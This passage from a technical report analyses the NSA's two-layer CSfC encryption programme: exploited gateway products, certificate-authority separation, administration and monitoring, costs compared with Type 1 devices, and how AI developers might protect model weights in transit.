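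CISA's order did not cover national security systems, so it did not bind CSfC customers. Customers who had followed the NSA's design may have been better protected. The attackers came in through the gateway's web-based VPN service, and the 2012 package required a filter on outward-facing interfaces that blocks web traffic. If set correctly, this filter would have blocked the attack from the black network, even with the flaws unpatched.

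### Other attacks in 2025 and 2026

Attackers exploited products from most of the large firewall vendors during these two years. The table gives seven more cases. The Components List shows when NIAP certified a product but not when the NSA listed it, so the last column is partly inferred from certification and removal dates.

| Product and date of disclosure | What attackers gained | How long it lasted | On the Components List at the time? |
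|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanti Connect Secure, January 2025 | Full control of the gateway without a login | More than three weeks before a fix | No |
| Fortinet FortiGate, January 2025 | Administrator control of the firewall | About two months before a fix | No; removed in March 2020 |
| Palo Alto Networks PAN-OS, February 2025 | Access to the management page without a login, and full control in combination with other flaws | Attacks began about a day after the fix and continued against unpatched devices | Very probably; NIAP certified version 11.1 in September 2024 |
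| SonicWall cloud backup, September 2025 | Copies of customers' firewall settings, including encrypted passwords | Settings remained useful until customers changed their passwords and keys | Probably not; the firewalls joined the list later |
| WatchGuard Firebox, December 2025 | Full control of the gateway without a login | Attacks began before the fix; the start date is unknown | No; removed in October 2022 |
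| Cisco SD-WAN controller, February 2026 | Administrator control of the system that directs an organisation's routers | Since at least 2023 | Not as a gateway, though the list includes routers it can direct |
| Cisco Secure Firewall Management Center, March 2026 | Full control of the server that configures firewalls | About five weeks before a fix | Very probably; NIAP certified version 7.4 in early 2025 |

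The list excluded some of the products with the worst records, but the NSA's archive does not show whether that was the reason. Products on the list also had serious flaws that attackers used. Evaluation can miss such flaws because a laboratory that searches for known flaws cannot find one that nobody has published.

In September 2025, the DoD Office of Inspector General reported concerns about NIAP's certification process that had emerged during an audit of the Pentagon's response to flaws in Ivanti's VPN products.

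### What these attacks would have done to two layers

In most of these cases, the attackers used a web page, a login service or a management system, not the IPsec tunnel. The CSfC design keeps such services off the black network. If the customer had mistakenly left one open on the outer device, the attackers would have reached the gray network. The customer would have lost one layer of encryption but no classified data, because the inner layer would still have protected it.

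The WatchGuard case is more worrying because the flaw was in the software that handles key-exchange messages, which a gateway must accept for the tunnel to work. WatchGuard's firewalls had left the list three years earlier, but a similar flaw in a listed gateway would have let an attacker take over the outer layer of a correctly configured system. The inner gateway would then have been the only protection, and it would have been weak if it contained the same flawed code.

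Someone who controlled the Cisco management server in the table could change the settings of every firewall it manages, and might be able to turn off an entire layer across an organisation's sites. In a CSfC system, the other layer should still work, because each layer has its own administration computers. A customer that had connected the two management systems for convenience could lose both layers.

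The SonicWall theft alone would not have broken either layer of encryption. The attackers could have learned which addresses and services a gateway accepts, which would help them plan an attack. A stolen file might also have contained encrypted pre-shared keys. Customers who run a classified system have good reason not to store its settings with a vendor.

An outside attacker also has to get through the inner layer to obtain classified data. The attacks of 2025 show how this could happen over time. Suppose a customer had an outdated Cisco ASA as the outer gateway and a Palo Alto Networks firewall as the inner one, and attackers had controlled the ASA since 2024. The attackers would already have been on the gray network when the Palo Alto flaw became public in February 2025. They would still have needed to reach the inner firewall's management page, which should be on a separate management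 network. If an administrator had mistakenly made that page reachable from the gray network, that mistake and two flaws in unrelated products could have exposed the data.

This example is hypothetical. The public accounts of these campaigns describe attacks on individual gateways and management servers, and none reports a breach of both layers of a CSfC system. This is only weak evidence that no such breach has occurred, because the government would probably classify one.

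### AI and the search for flaws

In January 2026, the maintainers of OpenSSL, one of the most widely used cryptographic libraries, fixed 12 vulnerabilities. The security company AISLE had found all of them with an AI system, in code that people had been examining for decades. Two vendors may both use a component like OpenSSL.

Three months later, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used in some firewalls. Anthropic said it ran about a thousand searches of OpenBSD for less than $20,000 in total, and that they also found dozens of other problems. The model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system, and built a working attack that gave it full control of a machine.

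The model found flaws much faster than maintainers fixed them, and more than 99 percent were still unpatched at the time of the announcement. Attackers can also use a patch to locate the flaw it fixes. Anthropic reported that the model could turn some published fixes into working attacks within about a day, for less than $2,000. Customers who take weeks to install a patch are therefore at greater risk than before.

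A well-staffed vendor can benefit from the same tools. In April 2026, a single release of Mozilla's Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that the model had found. Gateway makers can search their own source code before releasing a product, while an attacker often has only the finished software. Models can analyse finished software too, but the vendor starts with more information.

The effect on two layers depends on how many flaws attackers find and how quickly customers fix them. The table uses the earlier example of two independent layers.

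| Situation | Chance of a flaw in each layer in a year | Days until fixed | Chance that both layers are open at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier example | 5% | 14 | 0.02% |
| Attackers find twice as many flaws | 10% | 14 | 0.08% |
| The same, with fixes twice as fast | 10% | 7 | 0.04% |
| The same, with fixes four times as fast | 10% | 3.5 | 0.02% |
| Vendors remove half the original flaws before attackers find them | 2.5% | 14 | 0.005% |

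With a single layer, customers could make up for twice as many flaws by installing fixes twice as fast, but with two layers they would have to install them four times as fast, because the attacker's chance of breaking each layer doubles. If vendors find flaws first and halve the number in both products, the chance that both layers fail falls to a quarter of what it was.

The 2026 evidence suggests that the second layer has become easier to defeat for now, mainly because repairs have not kept up with discoveries. Faster patching does little against an intruder who already controls the outer device, as the Firepower case showed. Searching for flaws before release should eventually strengthen both layers, and the falling cost of searching makes it practical to cover a gateway's entire source code. NIAP's tests for network devices do not yet require such a search, so a customer cannot tell from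 a certificate whether anyone has done one.

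## Keys, monitoring and approval in a working system

Laboratories test gateways one at a time, before any customer has set a password or installed a key. The customer then decides which certificates each gateway trusts, who can change its settings and who reads its logs. Mistakes in these choices can defeat both layers even if neither product has a flaw. For example, an administrator with the passwords for both layers could turn off all the encryption in a few minutes. The NSA therefore bases the programme on layers that are "properly configured".

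### Why each layer has its own certificate authority

A certificate authority never handles the data, but whoever controls it can introduce impostors. An attacker who has taken over the outer layer's authority could read the outer tunnel without breaking AES:

1. The attacker creates new keys and has the authority sign two certificates for them, one in the name of each site's outer gateway.
2. The attacker finds a point on the black network that the traffic between the sites passes through, and answers each gateway in the other's name.
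3. Each gateway checks the certificate, finds a valid signature and sets up a tunnel with the attacker.
4. The attacker decrypts every packet from one tunnel and encrypts it again for the other, so the link still appears to work.

The attacker now has the packets as they appear on the gray network, with the inner encryption intact. Getting through the inner layer the same way requires a certificate from the inner authority, which normally runs on the red side, while the outer authority runs on the gray side. If one authority served both layers, a single theft would expose the data, no matter how different the gateways were.

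This attack works only on live traffic. The authority does not have the private numbers the gateways use in their key exchanges, so its signing key cannot decrypt previously recorded traffic.

Having separate certificate authorities for the inner and outer layers is not enough if the gateways trust both. Each gateway has a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts. If an administrator adds the outer authority to the inner gateway's list, perhaps to fix a connection problem, an attacker who controls the outer authority can impersonate devices in both layers. The gateway would still pass its laboratory tests because it correctly follows its list.

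The authorities also cut off lost or stolen devices. Each authority adds the certificate it issued to the device to a signed list of revoked certificates, which the gateways download. Either revocation should stop the device from completing a connection. A gateway that cannot download a new list has to keep using the old one, which may admit a stolen device, or refuse connections, which may cut off everyone else.

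If a system uses pre-shared keys instead of certificates, the people who generate and deliver the keys need the same separation, because a courier who carries the keys for both layers could copy both sets.

### Separate workstations and staff

Administrators control the outer devices from a workstation on the gray management network and the inner devices from another on the red side, so malicious software on one workstation should have no route to the other layer. The programme also divides duties among security administrators, who run the encryption devices; certificate authority administrators, who issue and revoke certificates; and auditors, who check the others' work. With separate staff for each layer, no administrator of either kind can defeat both layers alone.

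| Who turns against the organisation | Effect on the outer layer | Effect on the inner layer |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator of the outer devices | Can turn it off | None |
| Administrator of the inner devices | None | Can turn it off |
| Administrator of the outer authority | Can admit an impostor | None |
| Administrator of the inner authority | None | Can admit an impostor |
| Auditor | Can ignore signs of an attack | Can ignore signs of an attack |

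The table concerns encryption only, not data that an insider could copy directly from the red network.

Separating the roles is expensive for small organisations. If a different person fills each of the five positions in the table, a customer with one link and a handful of users needs five cleared specialists, or ten if each has a deputy. A short-staffed unit will be tempted to give one person two jobs. Giving someone both roles within one layer does much less harm than giving them the same role in both layers, which would let them defeat the whole design.

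Even in a system that follows the rules, some people and machines can touch both layers:

- **The integrator** may design, install and test everything, and so may know the initial passwords and settings for both layers.
- **The mobile user** carries a phone that may hold the private keys for both tunnels.
- **The person who prepares the phone** may load both sets of keys in one session.
- **The auditor** may read logs from both layers, which helps in spotting an attack but also gives one person a detailed picture of the system.
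- **The organisation's leaders** can give orders to both teams.

Customers can reduce some of these risks. After the integrator leaves, for example, the two teams can separately change every password and replace every key. A mobile customer can use a dedicated outer device, which puts the two layers' keys in separate hardware.

### Preparing the equipment

Customers have to prepare devices in an area secured for the classification of the data the devices will protect. A new gateway has no defences of its own yet, so anyone who can handle it could install altered software or copy its private key, and the encryption would later appear to work normally.

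Preparing a gateway usually involves installing the approved software, turning off unused services, and setting the traffic filters. The gateway then generates its own key pair and a certificate request, which contains only the public key. An administrator takes this request to the certificate authority for that layer and brings back the certificate, so the private key never has to leave the gateway. If the authority generates the key pair instead, as some systems do for phones, a copy of the private key may remain on the authority's computer or on the storage device used to transfer it.

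The customer then tests the whole system against the capability package, using a compliance checklist. For the campus wireless design, the NSA also publishes a document that matches each requirement to the security controls in CNSSI 1253, the catalogue for national security systems. An agency must already show its authorizing official that it meets those controls, so it can use some of the same evidence for both purposes.

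### Watching for traffic that should not be there

Monitoring is easier on a gray network than on an ordinary office network because few kinds of traffic belong there. Administrators can make a short list of permitted traffic and set an alert for anything else, such as an inner gateway trying to look up a website's address. They don't need to know what an attack looks like to do this.

Permitted traffic can also show signs of trouble. If the same phone certificate appears at two distant addresses at once, someone may have copied the private key. A gateway that normally sends most of its data during working hours may deserve attention if it sends as much at three in the morning. These alerts need more judgement, since a phone can change networks and a large backup can run at night.

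Separate monitoring systems for the gray and red networks preserve the boundary between the layers, but they can make related events harder to connect. Suppose an unfamiliar administrator account logs in to the outer gateway at 2:00, and the inner gateway rejects a strange packet at 2:05. Each event alone might look like a minor fault, but together they suggest an attack in progress. The customer can combine the records by sending gray logs to the red network through an approved transfer device that blocks traffic in the other direction.

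If an auditor reviews the logs once a week and intrusions happen at random times, an intruder has an average of three and a half days before anyone looks. Automatic alerts shorten this delay only if someone is on duty to respond to them.

### Patches and incidents

The NSA leaves the timing of patches to local policy, so one customer might install an urgent fix overnight while another with identical equipment stays exposed until a monthly maintenance period. Patching an isolated network takes more work, because someone has to download the update elsewhere, check its signature and bring it in.

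It makes sense to update one layer, test the link, and then update the other. If the first update is faulty or malicious, the second layer is still running its old software. Each team should also bring in updates on its own storage device, since an infected device used for both would expose both layers to the malware.

Customers must report security incidents to the NSA as well as handle them locally. A report can help other customers, because the NSA knows from its registrations which systems use the same product and can warn their owners. The affected customer first needs to find out whether the second layer is still sound. Replacing the outer gateway is not enough if its old certificate remains valid, because someone with a copy of the private key could still impersonate it.

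### Registration and yearly renewal

Customers must register a system before they use it to protect classified data. The NSA's customer web page, *Solution Registration*, describes registration as the agency's acknowledgement that the system complies with the relevant capability packages. *CSfC Overview*, a set of briefing slides by Dunker and Green, says that CNSS Policy 7 requires registration and that the authorizing official is responsible for it.

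In its 2017 answers to questions, the NSA urged customers to contact the registrar before finalising a design. Early contact matters most for a system that departs from a package, because the agency must decide whether to accept the extra risk, which slows the process. A customer who buys the equipment first may find that the NSA rejects the departure. The agency also considers Top Secret systems case by case, so approval of a similar Secret system does not guarantee approval of a Top Secret one.

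The customer has to revalidate the registration every year, which gives both sides a regular occasion to check for archived products, new package versions and changes to the system. But a system that complied at registration may not comply a month later. An unauthorised change made at a random time will go unnoticed for six months on average if only the yearly review would reveal it. Monitoring and local audits have to cover the time between reviews.

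### Who accepts which risk

Responsibility for a CSfC system is divided among several parties. In 2017, the NSA described three levels of approval, covering the components, the design and the connection to a network.

| Level | Who approves it | What remains for others to check |
|---|---|---|
| Components | NIAP validates them against its requirements | Whether the customer has configured them correctly |
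| Design | The National Manager, who acts through the Deputy National Manager | Whether the customer has followed it |
| Connection of the finished system | The customer's authorizing official | Whether the system stays secure in use |

By signing the December 2020 version of the NSA's *Solution Registration*, the authorizing official asserts that the system complies with the published package and accepts "the risk of fielding a CSfC solution". If the system departs from the package, the official instead acknowledges a deviation approval signed by the NSA, but still accepts the risk.

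Under the registration form, the authorizing official accepts the risk of fielding the system, including any weakness in the NSA's design. By approving a package, the Deputy National Manager in effect decides that its remaining risk is tolerable for national security systems in general. People often describe this as the Deputy National Manager accepting the risk in the design and the official accepting the risk in the system as built, which fairly summarizes who makes which judgement but not how the form assigns the risk.

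To make that decision well, the official needs the classified risk assessment that accompanies each package. The public package contains the rules, and the assessment describes the risk that remains when a customer follows all of them. The official has to weigh that risk alongside local knowledge, such as how valuable the data is and whether the organisation has enough staff. A design that the NSA considers sound may still be a poor choice for a site with one overworked administrator.

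The official who approves the system belongs to the organisation that wants it. This helps the official understand the mission and the consequences of going without a connection, but it also creates pressure to sign, especially when the equipment has arrived and users are waiting. The NSA's registration process provides an outside check, but it relies heavily on what the customer submits.

### What trusted integrators do

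The NSA "strongly encourages" customers to hire a trusted integrator, a company that has applied to the programme and met its criteria. Integrators can design, build, test and document a system, help register it, and support it once it is running. They are most useful to first-time customers, who may not yet know how certificates, filters and packet sizes interact.

An organization that hires an integrator still bears the risk. Its authorizing official must still sign for the system, and so needs staff who can judge the integrator's work. An integrator with many customers can also repeat the same mistake in every customer's system.

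### How well customers follow the rules

Public evidence on compliance is scarce. Registration counts show how many systems passed the approval process, but they don't measure how many install patches on time or keep their administrators separate. The DoD Inspector General's concerns in 2025 were about how products are certified rather than how CSfC systems are operated.

Intruders returned to a federal agency's Firepower device after it had been patched, which is indirect evidence that following an instruction may not be enough. The agency was not known to run a CSfC system, but a CSfC customer who recorded only whether a patch was installed could miss the same problem.

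### Central management with Enterprise Gray

The Enterprise Gray annex allows central management, which reduces the cost of this work. An organisation with 20 separately managed sites might need 20 outer certificate authorities, 20 gray workstations and at least 40 people to fill the two outer administration roles. A central team could do the same work with one authority, a backup and far fewer people. It could also keep someone on duty at night.

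Centralisation puts control of every site's outer layer in one place. An intruder there could change the outer gateways, issue false certificates for all of them, or rewrite the gray firewall rules that keep different classification levels apart. The inner layers should remain secure as long as separate teams manage them from the red side.

To illustrate how the risk changes with made-up numbers, suppose each management location, central or local, has a 1 percent chance of a breach in a given year, and each inner layer has a 5 percent chance of failing in that year.

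| Arrangement for 20 sites | Chance that at least one outer layer fails | Chance that at least one site loses both layers | Sites that lose both layers when this happens, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate management, independent inner layers | 18% | 1.0% | 1 |
| Central management, independent inner layers | 1% | 0.64% | 1.6 |
| Central management, inner layers that all fail together | 1% | 0.05% | 20 |

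The average number of sites lost per year is 0.01 in all three cases. Central management makes breaches rarer but larger, and using the same inner gateway everywhere can make them rarer and larger still. The third arrangement is therefore the worst for an organisation that could recover from losing one site's secrets but not from losing all of them, even though it has the lowest chance of a breach.

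The assumption of an equal 1 percent chance may be wrong in either direction. A central team probably has better staff and monitoring than a small site, but it is a more valuable target. A customer can limit the damage by dividing its sites between two or three management centres, each with its own outer authority, and by using different inner gateways for its most sensitive networks.

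## What is lost and gained against Type 1 devices

A customer that chooses CSfC takes on work that the NSA does for Type 1 devices. The agency reviews a Type 1 device's design in depth and often supplies its keys, and the customer runs one device at each end of a link instead of the two that CSfC needs. In return, CSfC offers a second layer of encryption, equipment from the open market and lighter handling rules.

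### What Type 1 certification involves

The NSA develops some Type 1 devices itself, and companies develop others with its help. An archived NSA web page, *Commercial COMSEC Evaluation Program*, describes one route for companies that make communications security (COMSEC) products. The company fills in a questionnaire and sends a detailed proposal. The NSA has limited resources for evaluations, so it picks the products that best meet national needs. If it accepts a product, it signs an agreement with the company and the two take part in a security evaluation. A maker of commercial gateways, by contrast, can start an evaluation by hiring a laboratory.

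The NSA looks for more than good algorithms. In January 2009, it wrote that it gave companies "extensive design guidance", and that Top Secret data needed "numerous other controls on manufacture, handling, and keying" as well as AES with 256-bit keys.

Certification includes examining a device's cryptography, other security functions, tamper resistance, electromagnetic emissions, manufacture and distribution, according to Curtiss-Wright's *Data-At-Rest Encryption Series* (2023). Curtiss-Wright, which sells both Type 1 and CSfC storage equipment, first wrote the paper in 2020.

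*Fault Simulation Requirements for Security Fault Analysis*, an internal NSA paper that won a prize in a 1986 essay competition and was released in 2011, shows how deep the design review can go. It describes how analysts worked out how electronic failures would affect a device's security. For instance, a stuck transistor might let unencrypted data bypass the cipher. The agency did this analysis for every new communications security design, and its software could model failures in single transistors, logic gates and whole systems. However, analysts could not model a commercial microprocessor if its maker kept the design secret, and even when the design was known, the work could take several months. Type 1 devices that contain commercial chips may therefore get a shallower review, though the NSA's current methods are not public.

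The emissions tests address a different risk, that someone nearby may be able to reconstruct unencrypted data from the faint signals electronic equipment gives off. The government calls the control of this leakage TEMPEST. To get a TEMPEST certificate, a company had to show the NSA that its product met a December 1992 standard, which was still in use in 2012. The NSA also certifies commercial equipment this way, and says that CSfC packages and protection profiles may include TEMPEST and anti-tamper requirements. A CSfC system can have both protections, but a customer can't assume that it does.

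Many Type 1 devices use classified keys from the NSA, though some storage encryptors generate their own. Government-supplied keys reduce the risk that a faulty device will choose predictable ones, but someone has to deliver, guard and account for them.

The handling rules depend on the device. Some Type 1 devices are classified. Others are controlled cryptographic items (CCIs), which are unclassified but usually tracked in a special accounting system that makes a custodian personally responsible for each item. The lightest rules are for cryptographic high value products (CHVPs), which contain only unclassified parts and algorithms and protect data up to Secret. Under CNSS's *Cryptographic High Value Products* (2012), an organisation can store and ship a CHVP that has no key loaded much as it would a computer or a military radio. Once someone loads a key, the device needs the same protection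 as the key, and the organisation must tell the NSA if it loses the device.

### What outsiders cannot compare

The detailed requirements for Type 1 devices are classified, and so are some of their algorithms. NIAP does not evaluate government equipment, so there are no public test results comparing the two kinds of device. The NSA's risk assessments for the CSfC packages are also classified.

Outsiders can compare the rules, prices and procedures of the two approaches, but not how often each fails against a capable attacker. Public lists of flaws don't help much, because researchers can buy a commercial gateway and publish what they find, while few people outside the government and its contractors examine a Type 1 device. The shortage of public reports about flaws in Type 1 devices is therefore weak evidence that they have few.

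### The two approaches compared

| Property | Type 1 device | CSfC system | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of design review | NSA analyses the design and advises the maker | Laboratories test functions and look for known flaws; NSA analyses some products | Type 1 |
| Independent barriers | One device, possibly with internal safeguards | Two layers, which may share some faults | CSfC |
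| Exposed code | Not public, but the device has a narrow job | Large general-purpose products, with filters to hide most services | Probably Type 1 |
| Speed of patching | Not public; changes probably need NSA review | Depends on the vendor and on local policy | Probably CSfC |
| Supply chain | NSA reviews manufacture and distribution; few suppliers | Commercial factories; usually two manufacturers | Type 1 against tampering, CSfC against dependence on one supplier |
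| Physical capture | Tamper protection, but some designs are secret | No secret algorithms; tamper protection varies | Depends on the device |
| Throughput | One round of encryption | Two rounds, and more bytes per packet | Type 1, with equally fast hardware |
| Cost | Expensive to develop; often one supplier | Cheaper devices, but more of them | Depends on the system |
| Staffing | Custodians and cleared users | Separate administrators for each layer, and yearly renewal | Usually Type 1 |
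| Delivery time | Short if a suitable certified device exists, otherwise years | Months, if the NSA's aim is met | CSfC for new needs |
| Foreign partners | Export controls and NSA release procedures | Easier to export, but the United States must own and operate everything | CSfC, by a small margin |

Vendors of commercial products can release a fix as soon as it is ready, but their products also seem to need more fixes. A Type 1 certificate normally has no expiry date, and Curtiss-Wright says the device needs recertification only if someone discovers a vulnerability. That saves work, but it also means that nobody has to re-examine an old design on a fixed schedule. General Dynamics' *High Assurance Encryption Secures Your Critical Missions* (2023), a sales document from the maker of TACLANE encryptors, lists only software upgrades, batteries and keys under maintenance for Type 1. For CSfC,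 it lists vulnerability alerts, new package versions and re-registration. The items it lists are fair, but it leaves out the time an agency spends accounting for keys and controlled devices.

General Dynamics also contrasts its "trusted supply chain" with the commercial one. A controlled supply chain makes it harder to slip an altered part into a device, but it can leave customers with a single seller. For example, BidPulsar's *KG-175F TACLANEs* reproduces a notice that the US Drug Enforcement Administration planned to buy encryptors from General Dynamics without competition. The KG-175F was the only model approved for two of the agency's classified networks.

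Someone who captures a commercial gateway may recover keys or settings, but learns no more about its design than they could by buying one. A Type 1 device may contain a secret algorithm, but the NSA has checked how well the device resists being opened. In SDM (2016), a trade magazine, the manufacturer Information Assurance Specialists promoted its CSfC equipment for places where an enemy might overrun the users. One of its products was called the "KG-175D Replacement Unit", after a TACLANE model.

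Two commercial layers of encryption on stored data can make a switched-off device unclassified, but the NSA warns that they do not protect the device's integrity while it is out of its user's control. Someone could alter a stolen laptop and return it, so a customer should not simply put a recovered device back into use.

CSfC's advantage in foreign use is less clear-cut than sales material suggests. Curtiss-Wright says that the United States may export Type 1 devices to the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but that even Japan, France or Germany may not be able to get them. It markets its own CSfC storage devices as free of the US arms export rules (ITAR). It also says that coalition partners can use CSfC to reach classified information without holding a CCI. This is convenient, but a partner government still can't run its own end, because the NSA requires US ownership and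 operation of every component. Some certified devices are also available to more countries than the Curtiss-Wright paper implies. Viasat's *IPS 250X Product Family MSRP Price List 2026* (2026) lists a $1,000 surcharge per encryptor for versions set up for NATO and coalition countries.

### Delivery times, prices and speeds

Most of the published figures come from companies that sell the equipment. The main exception is NSA's *Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) Frequently Asked Questions* (2012). The agency wrote that its traditional process of gathering requirements and having a vendor build a unique device often took four to five years.

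Later vendor estimates are shorter. In its 2020 paper, Curtiss-Wright put development and certification at 18 months to two years. Davis (2023), writing for the same company in *NSA-approved two-layer encryption approach slashes cost and development time*, estimated two to three years to reach full certification and a typical cost of several million dollars for a new development. The estimates may cover different stages of the work, so they don't show that the NSA has become faster.

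Government equipment can also run late. According to HigherGov's *Communications Security (COMSEC)*, a summary of an Army budget request, a new device for loading keys fell behind schedule in fiscal year 2025 because of higher integration costs and hardware security changes driven by the NSA.

These delays matter most when a customer needs something new. An agency that can use an existing Type 1 model avoids the development cost and only has to buy it, obtain keys and get approval to connect. A CSfC customer may also have to wait, because a product not yet on the Components List has to pass an evaluation of up to 180 days and the NSA's own review.

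Viasat's 2026 list price for one encryptor in its IPS-250X family of CHVPs is $15,120. A link between two sites needs two, for $30,240. A CSfC link needs four gateways, which together cost less only if they average under $7,560 each. The CSfC customer also has to pay for certificate authorities, separate administration computers and any firewalls. Vendors claim that one approach or the other is cheaper over its lifetime, but these claims are hard to check without comparable prices for complete CSfC systems.

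Encryption may also be a small part of a system's price. In one of Curtiss-Wright's Type 1 storage systems, the two encryptors made up 19 percent of the cost in 2020, so cheaper encryption could have saved the buyer no more than that.

Public speed figures do not give either approach a general lead:

| Equipment | Approach | Speed stated by the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Viasat IPS-250XM network encryptor, 2026 | Certified CHVP | 200 megabits per second in aggregate |
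| Curtiss-Wright DTS1+ storage, 2024 | CSfC | One-gigabit network ports |
| Curtiss-Wright HSR10 storage, 2024 | Designed for CSfC, but not yet listed | Writes 1.97 gigabytes per second |
| Curtiss-Wright UNS ground station, 2024 | Type 1 | Up to 2 gigabytes per second |

The storage figures are from Curtiss-Wright's *Data-At-Rest Encryption Guide* (2024). The two fastest devices are almost equally fast, even though one encrypts everything twice. The speed gap may be larger on network links, because each layer of encryption adds delay and extra bytes. General Dynamics says its Type 1 devices run at nearly full line speed and that CSfC adds delay, but its comparison gives no measurements.

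### Can two moderately trusted layers equal one highly trusted device?

The argument for equality has several premises, and each has a weak point:

1. Each layer is hard to break, because it uses approved algorithms and has passed independent tests. But the laboratories assume an attacker with limited skill, and real attackers have broken into products like these.
2. A flaw that defeats one layer will rarely defeat the other. But the layers may share code or administrators, and the same capable adversary may target both.
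3. An attacker has to get through both layers. This is true on the black network, but not on a phone that runs both layers and also holds the unencrypted data.
4. The customer configures and maintains both layers correctly. But there are twice as many devices to get wrong, and a small organisation may not have enough staff to keep the layers separate.
5. The chance that both layers fail is no greater than the chance that the certified device fails. But outsiders do not know either number.
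6. Breaking the encryption is the only way to get the data. But the inner device handles unencrypted data, so if it leaks that data through its electromagnetic emissions, the outer layer does nothing to help.

The fifth premise is the most important, and no public evidence can settle it. With the earlier invented figures, in which a tenth of failures affect both layers, the two would fail together about once in 140 years. A certified device would be safer if it failed less often than that, but it seems plausible that it could fail either more or less often.

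Security also differs from assurance, the engineering term for having good grounds to believe that a system is secure. A second commercial layer reduces the risk but provides no further evidence about the quality of the first. Two layers could therefore be as secure as a Type 1 device even though the evidence for their security is weaker. Conversely, a thoroughly reviewed device could have a flaw that the reviewers missed.

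### Can one certified device be enough?

The opposing argument is that a single device is a single point of failure. Even the most careful review may miss a flaw, and an attacker who finds it needs nothing else to read the traffic. If many agencies use the same model, the flaw affects them all. Keeping the design secret from adversaries also keeps it from outside researchers who might have found the flaw first.

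Keys are another single point of failure. From the late 1960s to 1985, John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, and his accomplices sold the Soviet Union key lists for the Navy's cipher machines. North Korea captured some of the same machine types with the USS Pueblo in 1968. With the machines and the keys, an adversary could read messages without finding any flaw in the cipher. Two layers with separate keys and separate staff would make this kind of theft harder, though one person with access to both sets of keys could still betray them.

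Fault analysis addresses part of this argument. If the NSA finds that one failed component would expose data, the designers can add a check that shuts the device down when that component fails. A well-designed device may therefore contain several safeguards, although they come from the same manufacturer and may depend on the same keys.

An organisation can also encrypt data in its applications before a Type 1 device encrypts the connection. This adds a second layer of encryption and keeps the NSA's design review, but it costs more and works only for applications that support it. It may be better than either approach alone for data valuable enough to justify both.

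### What the NSA says about equality

The NSA currently says that "CSfC has not replaced Type 1". It calls the layered designs an alternative and says it will use "the correct tool for the right job", depending on the customer's needs. It considers CSfC first, but this is a preference about how to buy equipment, not a ranking of the two by security.

Of the official statements, the CNSS instruction of February 2012 comes closest to treating commercial combinations and Type 1 devices as equal. It says that an approved combination of commercial products "may take the place of" a single certified government product to provide confidentiality and other security services. This means that the combination is an acceptable substitute, but not necessarily an equally strong one.

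In November 2017, the NSA's list of frequently asked questions included one about whether government equipment was "as secure as" commercial equipment. The agency replied that it used both, would look first to commercial products, and considered properly configured layers "adequate", but it did not say which was more secure.

Official definitions also leave open whether Type 1 ranks above CSfC. FedTech's *A Guide to Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) Capability Products* (2021) quotes the older definition of Type 1, which reserves it for systems that need "the most stringent protection mechanisms". That wording suggests a higher rank, but the 2015 entry that NIST's *NSA-approved product* reproduces omits it.

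The highest level of data that the NSA allows a type of system to protect roughly indicates the agency's confidence in it. A CHVP can protect data only up to Secret, while the NSA may approve a CSfC system for Top Secret case by case. The agency therefore seems to trust some pairs of commercial layers more than some single certified devices. Outside CSfC, Top Secret data normally requires either classified equipment or a CCI.

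None of these public documents, dated 2012 to 2026, says that CSfC and Type 1 devices provide equal assurance. A classified assessment may compare them directly.

### Which to choose for a mobile user and a fixed link

CSfC suits an official who connects to a Secret network from hotels better than a Type 1 device does. The official can carry an ordinary-looking laptop and, preferably, a small separate device for the outer tunnel, instead of a controlled device that a traveller can't guard all day. If a thief takes the laptop, administrators can revoke the certificates for both layers. The traffic is light enough that the second layer's extra bytes hardly matter. In 2021, David Ziska, then the NSA's deputy director for CSfC, told FedTech that the programme was "the only option for classified telework accommodation through commercial products".

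The laptop also needs two layers of encryption for its stored data, and the official should switch it off when leaving it. A portable CHVP could protect the connection at this level, but the official would have to carry another controlled device and guard its keys, and it would not protect files on the laptop.

A Type 1 device is better suited to a permanent link that carries large amounts of Top Secret data between two guarded government data centres, provided that the NSA has certified one for the required speed and classification. Both sites already have locked rooms and cleared staff, so controlled handling adds little work. Key delivery is simple because the link has only two ends, and using one device at each end means less delay and fewer settings to maintain. An adversary could record this traffic for years, so the deeper design review is worth paying for. A Type 1 model that relies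 only on secret keys delivered in advance also avoids the public-key exchanges that a quantum computer could break.

If no certified device is fast enough, the agency should not wait years for one. Two layers of MACsec, on equipment from different manufacturers, would be the best alternative if the sites have a suitable fibre or Ethernet connection. The agency would then need a separate team for each layer, either at each site or centrally.

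## Where an AI developer could use two layers

A private AI developer also sends secrets over cables it does not control. The most valuable are usually a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the research organisation RAND (2024), gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs and can run the model for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (words or parts of words), without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The thief also needs the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

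Research secrets are harder to contain. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and a later RAND report notes that algorithmic insights are scattered across code, documents, messages and people.

What an eavesdropper could gain depends on the link, and so does the value of encrypting it twice.

| Link | What an eavesdropper could gain | Likely attack | Would two layers help? |
|---|---|---|---|
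| Between accelerators, the chips that train and run models | Parts of the weights, training updates and users' data | Taking over a server or tampering with hardware | Very little; the chips have to do the encrypting |
| Between neighbouring buildings | The same, if one model runs across both buildings | Tapping the fibre | Yes |
| Between distant sites | Weights, training updates, code and research results | Tapping the fibre, or taking over equipment along the route | Yes, more than anywhere else |
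| To staff | Code, documents, messages and passwords | Stealing or infecting a laptop, or deceiving its user | Partly |
| To customers | Questions and answers | Posing as a customer | Rarely |

### Lines between sites

Power and cooling limit the size of a single data centre, so some developers train one model across several. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, gives the example of Microsoft, which connects its sites with dedicated optical fibre. The draft warns that attackers could intercept traffic on these links or insert themselves between the two ends.

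Dedicated fibre keeps other companies' traffic off the line, but it still runs through ducts and amplifier stations far from the developer's guards. Someone who gets into a duct or station can bend the fibre slightly and collect the light that escapes. CSfC's site-to-site design addresses this threat. Between neighbouring buildings, the developer may own both the fibre and the ground above it, so it can guard the whole route and use two layers of MACsec.

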